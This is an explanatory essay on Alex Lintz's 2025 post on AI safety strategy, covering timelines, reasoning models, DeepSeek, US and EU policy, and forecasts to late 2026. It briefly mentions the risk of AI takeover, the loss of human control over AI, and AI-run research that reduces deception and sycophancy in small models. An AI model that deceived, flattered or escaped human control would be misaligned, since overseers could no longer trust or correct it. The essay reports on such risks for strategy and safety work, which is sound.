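# "The Game Board Has Been Flipped": Alex Lintz's 2025 case for rethinking AI safety strategy

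## What did the post say, and what was it reacting to?

*The Game Board has been Flipped* is an essay on AI safety strategy that the researcher Alex Lintz published on 28 January 2025. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, and many people in the field worry most about existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Lintz wrote for those people, arguing that seven developments, most only weeks or months old, had made many of their plans obsolete and that they should reconsider what they were working on.

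Lintz is an affiliate of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a co-founder of the AI Safety Communications Centre and an independent researcher in AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions might steer AI. He previously worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and has run workshops on AI safety, according to IAPS's profile, *Alex Lintz*.

Lintz posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The EA Forum copy had 399 points, a tally of readers' votes, at one count. The site later asked users which of the posts they had upvoted proved most valuable in retrospect, and his essay made the top ten in *Your most valuable posts of 2025*. Only people who had upvoted the essay could name it, so the ranking doesn't show what anyone else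 thought of it.

### The news up to January 2025

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. On 20 December it announced o1's successor, o3, which scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models could solve no more than 2% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Leading mathematicians interviewed by Epoch AI, the research institute that built the benchmark, had expected the hardest problems to remain unsolved by AI for several years, according to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*.

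Lintz offered the score as a sign that AI was progressing faster than predicted, and mentioned "some controversy" without explaining that it concerned OpenAI's access to the problems. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 questions at the core of FrontierMath. It also had the solutions, except those to a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising, as Epoch explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Many of the contributing mathematicians had not known this. When Epoch later ran its own test of o3, the model solved only about 10% of the problems, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different subset of the problems. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The 25% is probably best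 read as what o3 could do with generous resources, and even the lower score was about five times the previous record.

Much of the rest happened within nine days, chronicled in Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025). China announced an AI investment fund on 19 January. Donald Trump returned to the US presidency on the 20th, and the heads of several technology companies attended his inauguration. On taking office, he revoked Joe Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, which had been the blueprint for American policy. Stargate, a new company to build AI infrastructure, was announced on the 21st with backing from OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese bank SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX. The partners intended to invest $100 billion in 2025 and $500 billion over four years. Lintz stressed "intend" in a footnote because they did not yet have the money. Microsoft separately planned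 to spend $80 billion on data centres in 2025.

On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value. Investors were reacting to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 worked on the same principle as o1, and DeepSeek had built it at far lower cost, though not as low as people first thought. R1 was also open-weight, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. DeepSeek had explained most of its methods as well. Lintz posted the essay on 28 January.

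People had also come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, had both recently said that they expected it within three years. Lintz did not formally define AGI, but wrote of systems that match or exceed humans in most important domains. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's median estimate was that AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs in roughly six to eight years, at least five years sooner than Cotra had thought in 2023. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of AGI had moved from about 2040 in early 2023 to about 2030, although it had changed little in recent months. Lintz acknowledged the potential for groupthink in these forecasts.

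### How extra computing power buys better answers

One of the seven developments was the arrival of OpenAI's o1. Until then, companies had improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more data, which takes a vast amount of computing power before anyone uses the model. Inference compute is the computing power used each time the model answers a question. With o1, OpenAI found a way to get better answers by using more inference compute.

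OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward signal strengthens whatever works, to train o1 to write out a "chain of thought" before its answer. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that this taught the model to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when stuck. The model does not use a separate search program. An explainer on the Alignment Forum, *o1 a technical primer*, describes the process as implicit search within the model's written reasoning.

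Once a model can do this, an operator can spend more on each question by letting it think for longer. OpenAI's charts show accuracy on a mathematics exam rising smoothly with thinking time. The charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute.

The operator can also have the model attempt the same question many times and then choose among the attempts. OpenAI tried this on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American high school students. GPT-4o, a model without the new training, solved 1.8 questions on average, while o1 solved 11.1 with one attempt at each question. The o1 score rose to 12.5 when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, and to 13.9 when it ranked 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function, a gain of 2.8 questions over a single attempt.

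Results in programming were similar. A version of o1 with extra training for coding contests scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems, under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

Running o3 could be expensive. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks, it scored 75.7% in a cheaper configuration and 87.5% in an expensive one, according to figures from ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet quoted by Willison (2024). The expensive configuration used roughly 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had also trained the model on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize noted in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that it had not yet tested a version trained without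 them.

Lintz drew two main conclusions. The first was that if customers can pay for more inference compute, and more compute produces better answers, then the richest customers will get the best answers and the top capabilities may move beyond ordinary people's reach. OpenAI had already begun selling a subscription at $200 a month. Lintz thought that donors might need to subsidise access for safety researchers, and that the rich might get richer by buying better advice. He still expected the average person to keep getting better models for some time.

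Lintz also inferred that takeoff, the climb from human-level AI to artificial superintelligence (ASI, or AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain), might be slower. In a common picture of takeoff, a company trains one human-level AI researcher and then runs a great many copies of it at once to build its successors. If each copy needs a hundred times the compute to think at the required standard, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Lintz guessed that there might be tens or hundreds of thousands of top researchers instead of millions, which "could slow takeoff speed somewhat". The estimate depends on how much compute each copy needs, and Lintz acknowledged, when discussing competition with China, that DeepSeek's version of o1 seemed far more efficient.

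He also thought a lack of training data would no longer hold back progress in fields where answers are clearly right or wrong, such as coding, mathematics and many sciences, because models can practise there against a reliable check. He was less sure about writing quality, and he described long tasks as unsolved. His caution fits OpenAI's own results, in which human judges strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural language tasks.

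### The seven developments

The table gives the main conclusion that Lintz drew from each development, in the essay's order.

| Development | What Lintz pointed to | Main inference |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | Company heads and forecasters expected AGI within a few years | People should be able to explain how their current work will have an effect within a few years |
| The Trump presidency | Many in AI governance had planned for a Democratic administration and had few allies near Trump | Policies and messages need rebuilding for Republicans |
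| The o1 paradigm | More inference compute gives better answers | The best capabilities may go to those who can pay, and takeoff may be somewhat slower |
| DeepSeek | A Chinese company had copied the o1 approach cheaply and published most of its methods | The US lead is perhaps 3 to 12 months, where the received wisdom had been about two years |
| Data centre spending | Stargate, and Microsoft's $80 billion | OpenAI may have a decisive advantage, and persuading the US government to care about safety matters more |
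| Internal deployment | Companies have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves | Outsiders will know less and contribute less, and rules that apply only on release will come too late |
| Absence of x-risk from mainstream discussion | Coverage of DeepSeek and Stargate had hardly touched on it | Safety advocates must work deliberately to get coverage |

Unlike Trump's inauguration and the release of R1, which had already happened, increased internal deployment was largely a forecast. Internal deployment means that a company uses a model for its own work before releasing it, or without releasing it at all. Lintz called this forecast "more speculative" and based it on companies' incentives. A company might earn more by using a strong model itself, for instance to trade shares, than by selling access to it, or it might prefer to use scarce computing power for AI research. With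 investors so eager, it would have less need for a public product to raise money, and it would have more to hide as governments joined the race. Lintz conceded that fierce competition could instead keep good models cheap and open. If the forecast was right, there would also be fewer "warning shots", visible failures short of catastrophe that might prompt people to act.

The last row describes a reversal. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and its prominent signatories drew wide coverage. For a while, Lintz thought the subject would stay in public debate. By January 2025 he judged that his side was "not on track to win the debate" in the circles that mattered, although much of the public was worried about AI.

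These developments led Lintz to doubt any strategy that relied on a long American lead over China. Under such a strategy, the United States would use its lead either to impose terms on everyone else or to slow down and solve the safety problems. Lintz now expected China to be close behind when AGI arrived. He also assumed that China could steal the weights of American models, since adequate security was too difficult and expensive to put in place soon. DeepSeek's stated goal was to release AGI openly, which would involve many other countries. He therefore considered an international agreement far more important than before, but he could not tell whether it had become more likely.

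### The advice

Lintz then warned that the rest of the essay was "far more speculative". He had not yet examined it in depth, and he was leaving the details to a later post so that he could publish quickly. The warning covers both the approaches he had lost confidence in and the ones he recommended. He was more confident about the developments themselves, though he expected many of his views on those to shift too.

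He thought these less likely to work than before:

- Work with the EU and the UK. Trump was unlikely to take regulatory ideas from Europe, and both were already scaling back their own plans for fear of retaliation. A Democratic administration after 2028 might pay them more attention.
- International agreements not built specifically with Trump in mind.
- A national law along the lines of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024.
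- Appeals to the American Left, at least in the near term. Lintz nonetheless warned against alienating Democrats, to whom he gave a 70% chance of winning the House in 2026 and a 50% chance of winning the presidency in 2028.
- Compute governance, meaning the control of AI development through access to chips. Export controls on China might not have time to bite. Lintz called this a small change of mind about what was still "a very important lever".

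The recommendations, in his order, were:

- Communications work, especially for the general public or a right-leaning elite. This took in demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour, media appearances, mass movement building and stories of how things could go wrong. Lintz thought that a good film about AI doom "could be a huge deal".
- Taking a job at a leading AI company, where researchers have the most advanced models and even a small cultural shift towards caution might count.
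- Organising inside those companies for better safety measures. He doubted that this was worthwhile if it cost the most conscientious employees their influence.
- Networking with the Trump administration, or working in it.
- New policy proposals to suit Trump's faction or influential members of Congress.
- Ideas for stopping people from using advanced AI to seize power.
- Research on strategy itself, including how long the step from AGI to ASI will take and what the world will look like after AGI.
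- Adopting AI tools for safety and governance work, and building organisations that can take up new ones quickly.
- Getting government to adopt "wise" AI advisers.
- High-risk investments in AI that would pay off enormously if timelines were short, so that there would be money to spend in the critical period.

Lintz listed communications first, but he had not settled what the communicators should ask for. He called this a bottleneck. The field still had to decide which policies were realistic, what to demand of the companies, and what general idea the public could support that would also address the risk.

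## Does a chance of AGI within four years justify changing what one works on?

Lintz wrote that someone who put "just 30%" on AGI arriving within four years could still reasonably make that scenario a top priority, while staying ready for longer timelines. He did not claim that AGI would probably arrive that soon. His reasons were that this scenario would come sooner and that preparing for it often sacrifices little if AGI takes longer. He did not spell out the reasoning in *The Game Board has been Flipped* but referred readers to an older write-up.

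### Comparing a fast plan with a slow one

Someone who doesn't know when AGI will arrive can still compare plans by taking the possible timelines one at a time. For each timeline, they multiply its probability by what the plan would achieve if that timeline turned out to be true. Then they add up the results:

value of a plan = sum over timelines of (probability × leverage)

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the second factor "leverage" in its note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026).

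Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of AGI within four years and a 70% chance that it takes longer, and that success is worth the same either way. A slow plan, such as founding a new research field, achieves nothing if AGI comes early and one unit of good if it comes late, so its expected value is 0.7. A fast plan achieves one unit if AGI comes early and some fraction of a unit, k, if it comes late, so its expected value is 0.3 + 0.7k. The fast plan is better only if 0.3 + 0.7k > 0.7, so it must keep more than about 57% of its value if AGI comes late. If success in the longer case is worth 1.5 times as much, the threshold rises to about 71%.

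If the chance is 30%, the answer depends heavily on Lintz's remark that preparing for short timelines sacrifices little if AGI takes longer. That is plausible for some kinds of work. As Forethought points out, research aimed at short timelines also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AGI is slow to arrive. A policy proposal tailored to one president's faction would probably keep much less of its value.

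Lintz also thought that plans needing several years of work "should be heavily discounted", such as very strong protection against the theft of AI models, if that was five or more years away. The formula alone doesn't justify a heavy discount. A 30% chance that AGI arrives before a slow plan produces results cuts the plan's expected value by 30%, so a slow plan that was twice as good as the best alternative before the discount is still the better choice.

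A commenter on the EA Forum made the same objection, arguing that someone who sees a 25% chance of AGI by 2040 should discount the value of a fifteen-year plan by only 25%. The commenter thought the real problem with the security example was that governments move too slowly to bring it about. If so, the plan is weak regardless of when AGI arrives.

Lintz can get a heavy discount from a 30% chance only by also assuming that the same effort achieves more if AGI comes soon. In the illustration, even a fast plan that was worthless in the longer case would win if success in the short case counted for more than 2.3 times as much as success in the longer case.

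### Whether effort achieves more if AGI comes soon

People who favour working on short timelines usually argue that each person can make more difference there, because the danger is greater and few others are preparing. Lintz also argued that on short timelines "we know the actors likely to achieve AGI" and can guess at their methods. Someone preparing for 2027 can study the companies and politicians who will probably matter, without having to guess who they will be, as they would for 2045.

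Forethought accepts that the neglect and danger of short timelines are reasons to focus on them, but argues that longer timelines leave more time to gather money and people and to understand the problem. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued for eight more years, it would be two to six times its present size.

The note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research:

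| Full automation by the end of | What Forethought expects | What gains value |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | One of today's leading American companies gets there first, in a world much like the present one | Detailed plans that use techniques already available; investments in the leading AI companies |
| 2035 | The US probably still leads, but China might; AI has had a decade to spread through the economy | Outreach to students; support for politicians who are still in junior offices |
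| 2045 | China and the US are about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is probably slower | The same slow work, and building up AI safety research in China |

Forethought also asked how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. It estimated that the future would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a very early transition carries more risk of a handful of people gaining extreme power. It valued the future 55–90% more highly in the 2035 case than in the 2045 case, mainly because it expected authoritarian governments such as China's to have more influence by 2045. These percentages rest on judgements about politics decades ahead, and Forethought published them in what it called a rough research note.

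The 30–50% figure sets a threshold for anyone trying to prevent a takeover. At the top of the range, someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have more leverage in the 2027 case only if they could cut it by more than 1.5 points there. Forethought found it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this threshold.

Forethought reached a different answer for funders. If AGI comes soon, skilled people will probably be in short supply, and donors will struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully. With more time, donors can build organisations and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research while humans can still control them. Forethought thought that work on making the future better once humanity has avoided a takeover probably had the most leverage if AGI was more than ten years away.

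Lintz, by contrast, gave everyone the same list of advice. The EA Forum commenter had asked what people who can't act on short timelines should do. Forethought's analysis suggests that a student who will have little influence before 2030 can believe AGI may well come sooner and still do more good by preparing for 2035.

### Research that AI could finish

The illustration assumed that a slow plan achieves nothing if AGI arrives early. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, disputed this assumption for research. If AIs become capable researchers within a few years, people can hand them unfinished work to continue. The better humans understand a line of research, the more precisely they can direct the AI, and the less they have to rely on its judgement about what is worth pursuing. Vladimir_Nesov had in mind subjects such as decision theory, where human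 effort alone might produce nothing practical for decades.

Some of the replies to Vladimir_Nesov concerned who would give the AI its instructions. Nikola Jurkovic argued that if AI companies direct the AIs doing the research, work that the companies' leaders don't respect will stop, so human researchers should be building credibility now. John Wentworth answered that outsiders could continue the work as long as at least one leading company kept selling access to its models. Lucas Teixeira doubted this, because the companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research.

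Charbel-Raphaël accepted that a half-finished paper is better than none, but thought short timelines would still make such research about ten times less useful. That estimate raises the value of the slow plan in the illustration from 0.7 to 0.73. Vladimir_Nesov's argument is therefore a good reason not to abandon a promising slow project, but it doesn't change the comparison much unless the AI can make far better use of unfinished work than Charbel-Raphaël expected.

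### Early doubts about the forecast

Other critics questioned the 30% itself. "You're in an echo chamber," one LessWrong commenter told Lintz, adding that the people he was listening to lacked good reasons for their forecasts. The commenter linked to TsviBT's 2023 post *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, which argues that AGI is not especially likely to come very soon. TsviBT wanted people to work on what would help if AGI were 20 or 50 years away, as well as on what would help within ten years.

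In the exchange that followed, the commenter suspected people of mistaking an AI that might do every routine task with clear, quick feedback, and might replace five or ten million workers, for one that could replace 500 million. Another commenter replied that AI could already do a little of everything the first thought it couldn't, and would get better at all of it with scale.

Another LessWrong reader argued that DeepSeek's success would delay AGI by making investors less willing to fund the next generation of models. If a drug company could copy a rival's product and give it away, the reader wrote, nobody would invest in developing drugs. The reader thought DeepSeek had done much the same to OpenAI, which had already cut its prices.

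The reply was the Jevons paradox, the observation that when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total spending rises. Demand for AI might have no limit, unlike demand for a drug, which is limited by the number of patients. The sceptic objected that prices had already fallen tenfold and hardly anyone had noticed, because the models' unreliability was holding customers back.

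The sceptic had a point about quality, but the feared collapse in investment did not follow. Better models brought in customers, and investors kept funding further development. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, had "exploded in usefulness and popularity" by April 2026. Anthropic later had a "blockbuster" stock market flotation, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

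### Progress by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

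The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year.

This was faster than some well-informed people expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast Lintz had cited, predicted that the longest horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about twelve hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative". The estimate for that model was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR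 had few tasks long enough to test it. The November figure of 27 hours was close to Cotra's original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

Progress in mathematics has matched what Lintz expected of fields with checkable answers. When he wrote, the impressive result was o3's score of 25% on FrontierMath. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. In November Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for a version of the problem without the outside force used in OpenAI's solution, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*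 (2026).

Lintz had been less sure about work without clear answers, and his caution there still looks right. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The sceptic in the echo-chamber exchange had made much the same distinction between tasks with clear feedback and everything else. If choosing what to research depends on this kind of judgement, AI could be superb at mathematics and software for some time before it can replace a research team.

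METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to the research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

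### Where the forecasts stand

Forecasts have moved in both directions since January 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. By the end of 2025, his own timelines had lengthened. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that figure to about 75%. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

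METR's assessment then changed their minds again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The group named METR's assessment as the biggest reason for the change, so the new forecasts depend heavily on evidence that the public can't see.

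Others have also come to expect advanced AI sooner. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain.

The three years that Altman and Amodei gave run until January 2028, and Lintz's four run until January 2029, so neither forecast has failed yet. Lintz's 30% now looks modest. For someone who puts the chance at 50%, a fast plan is much easier to justify. With equal leverage, it beats a slow plan if it keeps any value in the longer case, and it needs to keep only a third if success in the longer case is worth 1.5 times as much.

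### Investing in AI and using it for safety work

Two of Lintz's recommendations depend on how fast AI improves. One was to bet on short timelines by investing in AI, ideally with a payoff well before AGI. Forethought agrees that stakes in the leading AI companies are worth most if timelines are short, since over a longer period a slump could wipe out their value or new competitors could overtake those companies. But it expects money to be hardest to spend well if timelines are short. An investor who follows Lintz's advice could therefore become rich when there is little useful left to fund, which is why the early payoff matters so much.

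Share prices can also fall while AI improves. On 5 November 2026, the day METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). These falls show that an investor can be right about AI's progress and still have to sell at a bad time. They don't prove the advice wrong, because someone who bought in January 2025 would measure their return from that month's prices, not from the peak.

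Lintz's advice to adopt AI tools for safety work looks safer, because the tools are useful whether AGI comes early or late. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open-weight models. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

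AI models seem to be worse at choosing which research to do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that two scored near chance and one below it. For now, a safety organisation can give AI agents a well-defined fault to fix, but it still needs experienced people to decide which faults are worth fixing.

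## Did Trump's return and China's progress make the old policy plans obsolete?

Lintz's four-year window ends in January 2029, the same month as Donald Trump's term. Anyone who takes short timelines seriously therefore has to plan for AGI arriving while Trump is president. Lintz thought tweaking plans made for a Democratic administration would not be enough.

### Writing policy for one party

Lintz saw nothing partisan about preventing extinction, so he thought advocates had a reasonable chance of persuading Trump or people around him. Trump had made promising remarks about superintelligence and had seemed concerned in an interview with the YouTuber Logan Paul. But Elon Musk, who was close to Trump, had apparently done little about the risk. Lintz wanted new contacts in Washington and a different audience. "Fox News is the new New York Times," he wrote, and he suggested courting people like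 the podcaster Joe Rogan. He thought building bridges with the AI ethics community, which works on problems such as bias, was "probably counterproductive in the near-term".

A commenter on the EA Forum thought that proposals written for Trump's faction would backfire when power changed hands. The commenter wrote that this had already happened after safety advocates worked with the ethics community on Joe Biden's executive order. The commenter preferred to argue for safety on its merits and point out where it served conservatives' existing concerns, an approach they expected to be harder but to have longer-lasting results. Advocates would need votes from both parties anyway, the commenter added, because some conservative politicians would always side with their donors in the technology industry.

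Lintz had partly allowed for this in a footnote, where he suggested that some of the community keep working with the left because things could shift in 2026 or 2028. He gave the Democrats a 70% chance of winning the House in 2026 and a 20% chance of winning the Senate.

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, reports that they took seven Senate seats from Republicans to reach at least 54, and that the Associated Press expected them to finish with about 255 seats in the House. A single Senate result is weak evidence about whether Lintz's 20% odds were reasonable. But power in Congress changes hands in January 2027, two years after he advised people to write for Republicans.

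Democrats still can't pass a safety law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so with 54 seats they would need six Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require about 13 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives. Until 2029, a federal law therefore needs Democrats to bring it to a vote and either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. A bill designed to please only one side will fail, which favours the commenter's approach over a literal reading of Lintz's.

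### Congress stalls and the states legislate

Lintz expected a national version of SB 1047 to fail. The California bill would have made developers of the most expensive models adopt safety plans against catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits, with the state's attorney general able to sue them. He has been right about Congress so far. In late October 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

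Lintz did not discuss the states, several of which have acted on AI. Gavin Newsom, the California governor who vetoed SB 1047, signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed AI legislation.

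SB 53 also addresses Lintz's worry about internal deployment. Large developers must give California officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law gives the state some information about such use but no power to block it.

The federal government has tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every such federal move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. A dispute over Colorado's law has reached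 the courts.

Congress came closest to a compromise in June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page bill would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

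The draft is the best test so far of Lintz's advice to write proposals for influential members of Congress. A Republican put his name to compulsory audits, which SB 1047 had contained and SB 53 does not. But the audits came in exchange for giving up the state laws, the only binding American rules on catastrophic risk, and most of the support the bill needed was on the side that rejected this exchange. Democrats will have more bargaining power from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though they don't expect an end to the patchwork of state rules.

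### Whether Trump can be persuaded

Trump's own position on AI shifted considerably in the autumn of 2026. By then, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on the leading companies to slow down, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted safety measures to have time to catch up. On 14 September Trump telephoned a conference in Los Angeles where Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, was on stage dismissing predictions of doom. Over the speakerphone, Trump called the fears a "hoax", according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特朗普称AI风险可控，但不介意设置监管护栏* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

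Two weeks later Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI company leaders that included internal and external reviews of the technology. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that he praised their "self-policing" and that the details were not immediately available. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

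Days after the midterms, Trump sounded more open to AI guardrails. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and was willing to work on them with Democrats, as long as the rules didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) adds that he believed China had no such restrictions. China does regulate AI, and since 2023 it has required security assessments of many public chatbots.

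On 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and then ruled out a kind of regulation, though news agencies disagree about which kind. Bloomberg's report, carried in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". AFP reported that he opposed "globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Bloomberg's version would mean he had largely withdrawn the offer he made to Democrats ten days earlier, while AFP's would mean he had only repeated his objection to international control, leaving a domestic law possible.

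Lintz was right that personal access to Trump would matter. Bloomberg credits Huang with an outsized role in shaping White House policy on AI and China, and Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips and little patience with the idea of runaway AI. Safety advocates who followed Lintz's advice to network with the administration were competing with people like Huang. The accord and the task force show that Trump will accept some oversight if he can present it as his own and the companies agree to it, but he has not yet backed a rule with penalties for companies that break it.

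### Europe as the regulator of last resort

Lintz gave lower priority to work with the EU and the UK, partly because both feared retaliation from Trump. An EA Forum commenter disagreed about the EU, arguing that European rules matter more if the United States won't regulate, "since that might be all there is".

That argument depends on the Brussels effect, in which international companies follow EU rules everywhere because running one version of a product is cheaper than running two. The argument fails if companies would rather leave Europe than comply. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had launched its Claude chatbot in the EU months later than in other places. A third blamed the delay on data protection law, a problem that a company has to solve only once. The first commenter thought a complete withdrawal unlikely.

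The most relevant European rules are those for general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI and its rivals make. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with this part of the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, including the loss of human control over AI, and to report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole code. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

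Almost every leading American developer accepted European safety commitments in the first year of Trump's term, and none of them withdrew. That makes the commenter's case look stronger. But Lintz was right about the pressure. Trump threatened tariffs in August 2025 against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, and the EU has since postponed other parts of the Act. The rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were due in August 2026 and will now mostly apply from December 2027.

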